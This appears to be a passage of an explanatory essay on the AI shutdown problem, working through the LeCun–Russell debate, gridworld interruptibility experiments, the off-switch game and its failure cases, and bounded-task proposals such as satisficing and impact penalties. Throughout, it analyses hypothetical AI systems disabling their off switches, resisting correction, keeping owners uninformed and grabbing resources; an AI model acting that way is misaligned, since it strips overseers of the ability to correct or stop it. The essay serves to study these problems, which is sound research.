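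LeCun mainly argued that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, agreed that it would be odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill people but not priorities that rank a human life above a coffee. The model partly supports them. If p is 10% and there is no discounting, disabling the switch gains the robot 0.1 of a coffee, so any larger penalty for doing so removes the incentive. The penalty never needs to exceed 1, the value of the coffee.

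Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, reaches a similar result in a small simulated world where a "child" network can fetch water for thirsty people or work on a task of its own. A fixed penalty for harm can be enough if it is large and the child's gain from its own task is limited. If the child's own rewards can grow without limit, they eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. Balogh therefore uses a veto, which removes the harmful options before the child compares the rest. In another version, the child can remove the "mother" network that supervises it, and whether it does so depends on the size of its reward for care relative to its own reward.

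A penalty also has to cover the right actions. A robot that loses points for touching its switch may still gain by locking the door, or by setting off while its owner is on the phone. LeCun answered that the makers should be able to add terms to the objective when they notice bad behaviour. But a new term could also lead to fewer coffees, so the original objective may give the robot a reason to prevent the change, just as it may with shutdown. Bostrom makes this point about machines keeping their final goals unchanged.

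*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the more general point, in LeCun's favour, that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all of its goals taken together. A robot that values coffee, but values its owner's control more, would let him switch it off even if that meant no coffee. So to predict whether a coffee-fetching robot will resist being switched off, one also needs to know what else it wants and how much.

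When asked who would build a machine with the wrong objective, Russell replied that people do it "all the time". One of his examples was social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people and had to replace it. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because people correct bad side effects when they appear. Russell cited fossil fuel companies as evidence that correction can fail. He described them as profit maximisers that had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon.

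These examples show that people do deploy badly chosen objectives. They are weaker evidence about whether machines would resist being switched off, because in both cases people or companies resisted or made the changes, and no machine protected itself. LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, since developers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without referring to the objective. That objection is somewhat weaker now that a system such as Claude can spend a day and a half organising its own work on a mathematical problem.

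LeCun also argued that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if both had similar computing resources. Both defences raise r, so they would discourage a robot from trying if it knew about them. Russell objected that armed guard robots sounded "terrifying".

Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher who moderated the debate, thought the main disagreement was over whether people can handle the gap between what they want and what they tell machines to do. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk when the stakes are existential. That seems a fair summary of much of the disagreement. Russell's remedy is to leave the robot uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to let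 them switch it off.

### A robot that understands the request

The blog post *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, argues that the example conflates two different robots. One is the "Javan Roomba", a simple machine with a cup holder, whose programmers have decided in advance what coffee is and where to take it. It can spill hot coffee on somebody's ankle, but it can't plan how to stop people from switching it off.

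The other is the "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests that nobody trained it for, such as fetching coffee, asking Sandra whether the two o'clock meeting is still on, or finding a cure for Alzheimer's. To fetch coffee, it has to work out that the person wants a drinkable amount of liquid coffee soon, and that neither a route through Timbuktu nor a downloaded picture of a cup will do. The post asks why a machine that gets all of this right would then count the errand as a success even though it killed somebody on the way. A generally intelligent machine might have at least some safeguards without anyone adding them, because the understanding it needs to fetch the coffee includes knowing what the person would not want.

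This is the best version of LeCun's case because it challenges the first premise of the argument. The Servant's objective is to satisfy requests, and fetching coffee is only a means to that. One commenter replied that the danger then moves to the new objective. A machine that scores points for satisfied requests could fetch coffee perfectly and explain its method in full, while breeding creatures in the basement that constantly make easy requests. It would understand that its owner doesn't want this, but its score would still count only satisfied requests.

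Another commenter imagined a powerful learning system with a rough, handwritten definition of fetching coffee. It sends an enormous quantity of caffeinated ice to the point in space where the Earth was when the system was first turned on. This system fails the post's test of understanding, but it still can't get coffee if it's dead. The same commenter described a robot that learns from human ratings. Raters penalise it for spilling coffee, so it learns not to. But its training never includes a chance to speed up a delivery by killing someone, so it never learns to avoid that. The post's author thought this robot was more like a badly tested self-driving car than a threat to humanity.

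The author also denied that adding a button that disables humans would turn the Javan Roomba into an example of instrumental convergence. Such a machine would head for its target with the button held down, much like dangerous industrial machinery. A commenter who was working on a proof of instrumental convergence replied that the conclusion follows if the machine can work out an optimal plan, its model of the world includes the relevant facts, and its discount factor is close enough to 1. The coffee formula has the same three requirements, and the table shows how much the last one matters. The author answered that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the model, which is true because a robot whose model contains no off-switch has no plan for disabling it.

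### Optimal robots and trained robots

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence in 2019, later called the debate really confused. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and the objectives they thought a machine might have, and then argued about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or how likely a machine is to learn to seek power. Russell's MDP bears only on what is optimal. Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward gives a trained system its goal. He thinks rewards shape the system's behaviour during training, so a robot rewarded for coffee would not necessarily try to maximise coffee.

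Experiments in grid worlds, simulations on a board of squares, show that the distinction matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes one in which an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a square that interrupts it half the time. An interrupted agent must stay there, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can turn off the interruptions by stepping on a button, but this makes its route longer.

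Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the button adds 4. The direct route then scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30, while the route with the button always scores 36. The incentive to press the button is therefore 66 points. Much of this comes from the points the agent loses while it stands still. If an interruption simply ended the episode after 5 steps, the direct route would average 17.5 and the incentive would fall to 18.5. The design therefore exaggerates the incentive compared with Russell's robot, for which being off is worth zero.

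Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained each kind 20 times from random starting points, for a million steps each time, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The A2C agent learned to press the button, but the Rainbow agent did not, although both had the same task and rewards.

The difference lies in how Rainbow learns. It uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is on the assumption that the agent will choose the best actions afterwards. When an interruption replaced Rainbow's move to the left with a move up, which kept it in place, the program recorded the move as "up". Rainbow's estimate for moving left therefore came only from the times it moved left, which brought it closer to the goal. The interruptions never made the corridor look worse, so Rainbow never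 learned a reason to turn them off. The researchers had to change the program slightly to get this result, because recording the move Rainbow had chosen would have counted the interruptions against moving left.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove a more general version of this result in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward can favour policies that disable an off-switch in advance. Q-learning instead settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. But an agent that doesn't account for interruptions when it learns also doesn't account for damage that changes what its actions do. A coffee robot trained this way would leave its off-switch alone, but it wouldn't learn to protect its wheels.

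The reward can produce similar behaviour even when nobody threatens to switch the agent off. Conitzer mentions an experiment in which agents trained to be curious avoided dying in video games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, but the beginning had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl, 2017) changes how much reward the agent loses when it is interrupted. When a human operator takes over the robot, the system connects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation in which it continues to receive rewards. In the coffee model, the robot would get its point for delivering simulated coffee. If that point were worth as much and came as soon as the real one, walking would score γ^n whether or not anybody interrupted, and disabling the switch would only waste d steps.

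## A coffee robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Russell's remedy for the coffee robot that disables its off switch is to give it the objective of doing what its owner wants, but leave it unsure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that she doesn't want the coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, presents a small mathematical model of this idea. In the model, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave its switch alone. Most later work on the game is about when that reason disappears.

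### Act, switch off or wait

A robot is about to fetch a coffee. Let U be the value of that coffee to its owner, which is negative if, say, her doctor has told her to give up caffeine. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both receive the same score. The robot moves first and has three options. It can disable its off switch and fetch the coffee, which scores U. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the owner to either switch it off, which scores 0, or let it go ahead, which scores U.

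A rational owner lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore scores U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait can act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected score, so it gets max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the expected value. The incentive to wait is the difference:

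E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This difference is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot gives some probability to a good coffee and some to a bad one, the difference is greater than zero and waiting is the single best option.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot when U is −10. The robot therefore has an incentive of 6 − 2 = 4 to leave the switch working, even though it thinks she probably wants the coffee.

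The result depends on the owner's choice being connected to U. Lightning that shut the robot down 40% of the time would stop it as often as she does, but it would stop good and bad errands alike. Leaving itself exposed to the lightning would score 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it gets by acting, so the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her. Her decision gives the robot information about whether U is above or below zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

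### The robot's doubts and the owner's mistakes

Real owners sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose she makes the wrong choice at rate ε, whether the coffee is good or bad. Waiting then scores

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε,

which is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4.

More generally, if the robot gives the good case a probability g of at least one half, acting scores 20g − 10 and waiting scores 10g − 10ε. The robot therefore defers only if ε is less than 1 − g, meaning that its owner makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting alone.

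| Robot's confidence that she wants the coffee | Acting | Waiting, if she never errs | Incentive to wait | Error rate above which it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

As the robot becomes sure of U, its incentive to wait shrinks to zero, and a robot that is certain has a reason to disable the switch if it expects its owner to make any mistakes. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But under the same formula, a car that is sure enough of U also has a reason to disable the switch when its passenger is an adult.

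The robot's choice also depends on which kind of mistake the owner makes. If she never stops a good coffee but lets bad ones through at rate ε, waiting scores 6 − 4ε, which never falls below the 2 the robot gets by disabling the switch. If she stops every bad coffee but also stops good ones at rate ε, waiting scores 6 − 6ε, and the robot disables the switch once ε is above two thirds. Conitzer objects that deference is useful only if people can judge when to shut an AI down and then do so, instead of keeping it running for the benefits. He thinks that "neither is a given". In this game, an owner who can't bring herself to press the switch gets the bad coffee, but the robot still has no reason to disable the switch.

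People probably also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an owner who lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic owner. With β = 5, she misjudges a coffee worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

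The machine may also make a mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first raises this to 40.5, because it avoids a one-in-ten chance of booking a hotel she dislikes, with an average loss of 5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer over a noisy line. If Rob mishears at rate m, following the answer is worth 40.5 − 41m, so asking is better than booking only if m is below about 1.2%. Above that rate, Rob could hear a "no" and still calculate that booking has a positive expected value.

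Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't fix the problem by making it as unsure as possible. More uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Asking also takes up the owner's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post about the assumptions behind the game, gives the example of a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. If the owner lost half a point for each question, the robot in the table would ask when it was 90% sure and go ahead without asking when it was 99% sure. In the game, going ahead without asking counts as bypassing the switch, although such a robot might still stop when told to.

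### Robots with the wrong model

The calculations so far also assume that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows.

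In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. Nine machines out of ten have the correct formula for the score. The tenth has a sign error, and calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The risky option always scores higher under its formula, so it takes that option whatever the human recommends.

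Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the harm occurs. The faulty machine ignores the order. Its model has her choosing at random less than 1% of the time, and its formula implies that no rational person would give up 2 or 54 points for nothing, so it treats her order as one of those random choices. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers the average score by 2.5, while the other 95% can add at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the machine. If the machine obeyed shutdown orders regardless of its formula, and couldn't avoid the point at which they arrive, the human could get an average of 0.9.

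This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey objects that an off switch is supposed to work when everything else has failed, whereas this one works only if the programmers got the rest right. Overconfidence is a subtler mistake than a sign error, but it has a similar effect. Suppose the true chance that the owner wants the coffee is 60%, the robot puts it at 99.9%, and she makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. Given the true chance, waiting scores 5.9 and acting scores 2. But the robot calculates that acting scores 9.98 and waiting scores 9.89, so it disables the switch.

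Later papers draw much the same lesson. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, a machine that estimates human preferences with a machine learning model leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against models that fail to represent uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the two conditions for deference. The machine's uncertainty has to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the machine has to treat human interventions as reasonably rational.

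*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) offers a partial remedy. It finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model of the human's preferences leaves out something she cares about, and obeys more if the model includes things that don't matter to her. Designers who want to err on the side of obedience should therefore give the robot a richer model. A coffee robot's model, for example, should allow that its owner might care about the price or the length of the queue. The paper also proposes that the robot obey at first while checking whether its model predicts the orders it receives, and keep obeying if the model fails to predict them.

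Carey replies that this check can also fail if the machine confuses two of the human's instructions. Suppose a coffee robot's software records both "regular" and "decaf" as "regular". The owner orders decaf every morning, the model predicts "regular" every morning, and the check finds no errors. After the trial period, the robot brings her regular coffee every day. If it had confused "shut down" with another instruction, it could permanently ignore her orders to stop.

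### Once the robot has learned enough

In the game, the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, turned this into a general objection and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers to its owner because she knows something it doesn't. It would often do better to learn that thing by watching her and then act on it without her. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down in the meantime. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute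 between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, illustrates the problem with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but asking people would not lead it to reconsider the paperclips.

Suppose the robot also has later errands to run, worth V in total if it is still on, and that it can learn by watching its owner whether she wants this coffee. If it waits for her decision, she switches it off in the 40% of cases where the coffee is bad, so it scores 6 + 0.6V on average. If it disables the switch, watches her, and fetches the coffee only if she wants it, it scores 6 + V on average. Its incentive to disable the switch is therefore 0.4V.

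*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a similar case with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human, who knows it is harmful, tells the robot to shut down. But the second action might be good and 99 rounds are left, so the robot stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes the second action in the next. The post proposes giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the robot stay on. She can then order a shutdown only when the robot has nothing useful to do, in which case V is zero and the robot has no reason to resist. This works only if she uses the two answers correctly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also lets the human communicate more. In its version of the game, she sends the machine a shutdown command along with her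 preferences about everything else.

One reply to MIRI is that a robot that has really learned what its owner wants will do it, so it hardly matters that the robot no longer defers to her. The danger arises if it has learned the wrong thing. One commenter on the post attributes this danger to wrong models of how people's actions reflect their values, or to a range of candidate values that leaves out the right ones. Further observation can then make the robot more confident in a wrong answer, as with the paperclips. This view seems right, and it makes MIRI's objection a version of Carey's. The disagreement is then about whether anybody can specify a range of possible goals that is sure to include the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew its owner's preferences perfectly could need an off switch, because she might know a fact that it doesn't, such as that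 somebody has put salt in the sugar bowl.

Designers might instead try to keep the robot permanently unsure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that observation alone sometimes leaves doubt. Suppose an owner who wants coffee always walks to the coffee machine, while an owner who wants any hot drink is equally likely to walk to the coffee machine or the kettle. A robot that starts at 50% for each and sees her walk to the coffee machine can become only two-thirds confident that she wants coffee specifically. The paper treats this as a limitation of learning by observation, but the remaining doubt could also give the robot a reason to ask her, provided her answer would settle the matter. If her answer would be unrelated to what she wants, the robot has no reason to wait for it.

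### What the owner can't see

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, an AI assistant has a program that may delete some files for its owner. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program scores 0, and running it scores as follows:

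| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the owner has to decide without knowing which code it has. She switches it off on version 1.0, where running the program scores −1 on average, and lets it go ahead on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average score is 1.

The owner and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The legacy cases score +3 and −1. In the modern cases, the owner stops the program on version 1.0, which scores 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which scores +5. The average score is 7/4. The assistant bypasses its off switch half the time, although the owner is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

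If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could avoid both bad outcomes. The average score would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one party knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the owner more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the owner at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always waits. When she sees the full number, the best average score rises from 1 to 4/3, but to reach it the assistant has to run one of the two types of code without asking. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also change its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting.

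This may not be a failure, since the assistant bypasses the switch only when that gets the owner a higher score. Garber and colleagues answer that the score may not capture everything she cares about. They also find a case in which the owner decides without considering why the assistant is waiting, and giving her more information lowers the score. The assistant would then have a reason to keep her less informed. They leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

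### Machines that avoid information

Neth's other objection concerns the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The mathematician I. J. Good's version applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard rule. Neth argues that an AI agent may not meet either condition.

A cautious agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer not to ask, because asking adds the risk of a misleading answer. One could decide not to build such agents, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk themselves and might want an assistant that reflects this.

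The second condition is difficult to meet even for an ordinary maximiser. Conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced machine would assign some probability to updating incorrectly. However small that probability is, there are situations in which an expected utility maximiser should refuse free information. Those situations may be rare, but the guarantee no longer holds. Neth also assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules of this kind, and notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

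## Filling a cauldron: tasks with a definite end

Giving a machine only small jobs that it can finish would be a simpler safeguard than making it unsure of its owner's wishes. But even after filling one cauldron or making a million paperclips, a maximiser could still have a use for resources and for staying switched on, because it can nearly always become a little more certain that it has finished.

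### The broom that kept pouring

Nate Soares (2017), then the executive director of MIRI, described this difficulty in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey programmed the broom to look for actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. He thinks the flood is a fairly realistic picture of what a generally intelligent machine would do with this program.

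Even though the broom can never earn more than 1 point, it has an incentive to keep working after the cauldron looks full, because, as with the proof, its expected score is its probability of success. A point for every bucket would reward overfilling more obviously. If the broom puts its probability of success at 0.99 and could raise it to 0.999 by standing guard with another bucket, doing so would add 0.009 to its expected score. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 would add another 0.0009. Soares suggests that the broom might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

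Soares gives Mickey a score that counts more outcomes than the broom's. Mickey loses 10 points if the workshop floods and a million if somebody dies, and gains 0.2 if the result is funny. Suppose that raising the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9999 carries a 1% chance of a flood. That step would raise the broom's expected score by 0.0009 but lower Mickey's by about 0.1.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same argument about a machine that has to paint one car pink. If each extra erg, a tiny amount of energy, slightly raises the probability that at least one car is pink, the machine has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe. This incentive never ends, but it quickly becomes weak, because once the broom reaches a 0.99 probability that the cauldron is full, everything else it could do is worth at most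 0.01 in total.

### Goals that no later event can undo

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that some finite goals give a machine no reason to survive their completion. He pointed out that the usual argument for self-preservation depends on the machine having goals that need constant upkeep, or that it can achieve more fully by continuing to work on them. Once a machine has achieved a one-time goal, no future event can undo it, so the machine's survival no longer helps achieve the goal.

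Whether "fill the cauldron" is a one-time goal depends on when the cauldron has to be full. Suppose the broom is certain that the cauldron is full now, but each hour there is a 0.1% chance that something will empty it for good unless the broom is there to prevent it.

| The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full | Score if it stops now | Score if it guards perfectly | Incentive to guard |
|---|---|---|---|
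| at least once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| at noon, two hours from now | 0.998 | 1 | 0.002 |
| throughout the next day | 0.976 | 1 | 0.024 |
| throughout the next year | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.9998 |

Only the first row describes a once-off goal that the broom has already achieved. The job in the last row gives the broom almost as much reason to stay switched on as it had to fill the cauldron, even though the job sounds just as finite. The noon version becomes once-off after noon has passed.

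A one-time goal gives no protection until the machine achieves it, so the coffee robot can have a reason to disable its off switch on the way.

Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that once the goal is achieved, every action has the same value to the machine, zero. He thinks it would most likely go quiet, carry on with some leftover subgoal, or act at random in something like an epileptic fit. It would have no reason to resist being switched off, but it would also have no reason to avoid breaking things, so it isn't necessarily safe. Its designers would have to give it a default, such as stopping.

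### Counting to a million

Yudkowsky's argument assumes the machine knows it has succeeded. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drops this assumption in its example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine might always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. Carrying on and building more infrastructure could therefore always have a higher expected score than stopping.

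Suppose the machine is 99% sure that it has made exactly a million paperclips, and each recount finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining mistakes. One recount raises the probability to 0.999, a second to 0.9999 and a third to 0.99999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never zero, so a maximiser with nothing else to do never stops counting. Because the goal is exactly a million, the machine can't make a few thousand spares as insurance, as it would if the goal were "at least a million".

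A recount is useful only if it can lead to a correction. If a faulty sensor always reads 999,999 as a million, the hundredth recount is useless, and the machine has a reason to build a different sensor instead. If the machine suspects that its whole world is a dream but can do nothing to test or fix that, the suspicion gives it no reason to act. So Bostrom's machine keeps building only if it expects more equipment to help.

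A deadline can remove the incentive to keep working. If the million paperclips have to exist at midnight, a recount after midnight may show that the machine failed, but it can't change the score, so the machine has no incentive to continue even if it is only 99% sure it succeeded. Before midnight, the deadline gives it more reason to take extra equipment at once, as with the one-hour search for a proof. The machine may also be unsure of the time. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that midnight hasn't come yet, and a 1% chance that the count is wrong, further checking could raise its chance of success by at most about 0.00000001. A pure maximiser would pursue even that gain if checking had no downside, but almost any downside would outweigh it.

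Repeating the job each year changes the incentives again. Suppose seizing a city's computers for a better recount adds 0.0001 to this year's score, but has a 1% chance of provoking people into closing the factory before it makes next year's million. The seizure then gains 0.0001 this year but loses an expected 0.01 or so from next year's score. The machine now has a good reason not to seize the computers, but also a reason to stay switched on until next year.

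So Yudkowsky's point holds if the goal needs to be achieved only once and the machine either is certain of success or can no longer affect whether it succeeds. Otherwise Bostrom's point holds, and how strongly depends on how much doubt remains and how much of it the machine could remove.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky later proposed a harder finite task. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing more. The strawberries must be identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Nobody knows how to make such a pair, so the AI has to be very capable. Stopping afterwards would show that its makers can keep that capability within limits. Soares mentioned an easier version, putting one strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. He said he couldn't build a smarter-than-human AI that did even this, however large a computer he had.

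Success is much less certain with the strawberries than with the cauldron. Suppose there are ten million pairs of cells to compare, and each pair matches with probability 0.9999999. The chance that they all match is about 37%, so better instruments and more computers could raise the score by up to 0.63.

Making "do nothing more" part of the score would shift this incentive to before the task ends, not remove it. An AI that loses credit for acting after it puts down the plate has no reason to guard the strawberries later, unless the task also requires them to stay there. But it still has a strong reason to build the laboratory, run the checks and secure the building beforehand.

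It is also unclear what "nothing more" allows. The AI has to get the atoms for the second strawberry from somewhere, and if it invents a way to copy living tissue, it has changed the world even if it publishes nothing. Under a literal reading, an AI that cared about people would also fail, because it would want to help if the person holding the plate began to choke. The task is a good way to test whether an AI can stop, but it doesn't describe well what anybody would want from one.

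### Settling for a good enough plan

Soares says that Mickey, in some intuitive sense, wanted the broom to "not try too hard". In his slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, he calls a goal a "Task" only if it is bounded in space, in time, in how far it can be fulfilled, and in the effort needed to fulfil it. Capping the score at 1 point limits only how far the goal can be fulfilled.

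The best-known way to limit effort is satisficing. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. Suppose Mickey sets the threshold at 0.95 and the broom has three plans. It can fill the cauldron and stop, which scores 0.99; fill it and stand guard, which scores 0.999; or seize the town's waterworks, which scores 0.99999999. A maximiser has to choose the waterworks. A satisficer may stop after filling the cauldron, because it doesn't need a higher score. But it may also seize the waterworks, since that plan passes the threshold too. Its choice depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. If it picked at random from a list of three ordinary plans and 97 extravagant ones, it would choose an extravagant plan 97% of the time.

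The threshold also has to be within reach of an ordinary plan. At 0.995, filling the cauldron and stopping is no longer good enough, so the satisficing broom has to guard the cauldron or do something more drastic. A lower threshold makes the broom less useful, because at 0.95 it may settle for a careless plan that fails one time in twenty, even if a plan that fails one time in a hundred is just as easy and no more dangerous.

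Arbital also warns that a satisficer may find it acceptable to build a maximiser, since this is effective and may take the satisficer little work. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. At many steps in its reasoning, a machine could as easily take the highest-ranked option as a random good one, so a satisficer has no reason to remain one. Soares has a related worry that a system's overall goal may be limited while the goals of its parts are not. For example, a subprocess might try to use memory as efficiently as possible.

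### Charging for effort

A penalty for effort gives the machine a reason to stop, as the penalty for using computing power did for the machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. If each recount of the paperclips reduces the score by 0.0001, the first two are worth making, since they gain 0.009 and 0.0009. The third would gain only 0.00009, so the machine stops after two, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong.

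A penalty on a machine's effort has to cover work that other machines do on its behalf. If the paperclip machine spends three units of effort building a helper, and the helper then spends a million units on recounting, a penalty on the first machine's own effort misses nearly all of the work. Arbital compares this to a very clever person who builds an AI to do a job out of laziness. Arbital would allow a mild machine to build another equally mild one, but not a maximiser.

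Capable systems also need effort to be useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers making agents optimise less strongly, on the idea that finding a way to cheat takes more searching than finding the intended behaviour. It rejects this safeguard as not worth the significant loss in performance, because weaker optimisation would restrict all of an agent's planning and acting, including the harmless parts.

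The same work is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. In myopic training, the developer doesn't update the system on outcomes beyond a certain horizon, so the system gets no reward for elaborate preparations that help only after that. The work cites a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval of the individual steps, avoided multi-step cheating in language model agents. One of the tasks was test-driven software development. A broom trained this way would learn nothing from how full the cauldron was next week. The restriction is narrower than a general penalty on effort, but it also prevents the agent from learning any good long-range plans that the people approving its steps wouldn't recognise.

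### Charging for side effects

Another approach is to charge for the changes that a plan makes to the rest of the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a general form of this in 2017. The machine compares the world in which somebody switches it on with the world in which nobody does, and loses points in proportion to the difference. If u is the score for the task, R the size of the difference and μ its price, the machine maximises

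u − μR.

Suppose filling the cauldron has an impact of 1 unit and guarding it has an impact of 5. Diverting a river through the workshop makes a full cauldron 99.99% certain but has an impact of 1,000. Doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact.

| Price of impact, μ | Fill and stop | Fill and guard | Divert the river | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | divert the river |
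| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.994 | −0.0001 | guard |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.949 | −9.0001 | fill and stop |
| 1 | −0.010 | −4.001 | −999.0001 | do nothing |

Any penalty between about 0.002 and 0.99 points per unit of impact gives Mickey what he wants. The penalty is harder to set for the task of copying a strawberry. If the least disruptive way of copying one has an impact of 1,000 units and the task is worth 1 point, an AI will attempt it only if the penalty is below 0.001. With a penalty that low, the broom would still guard its cauldron. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that people want some of the effects a machine could have, and much of their paper is about how to allow those effects.

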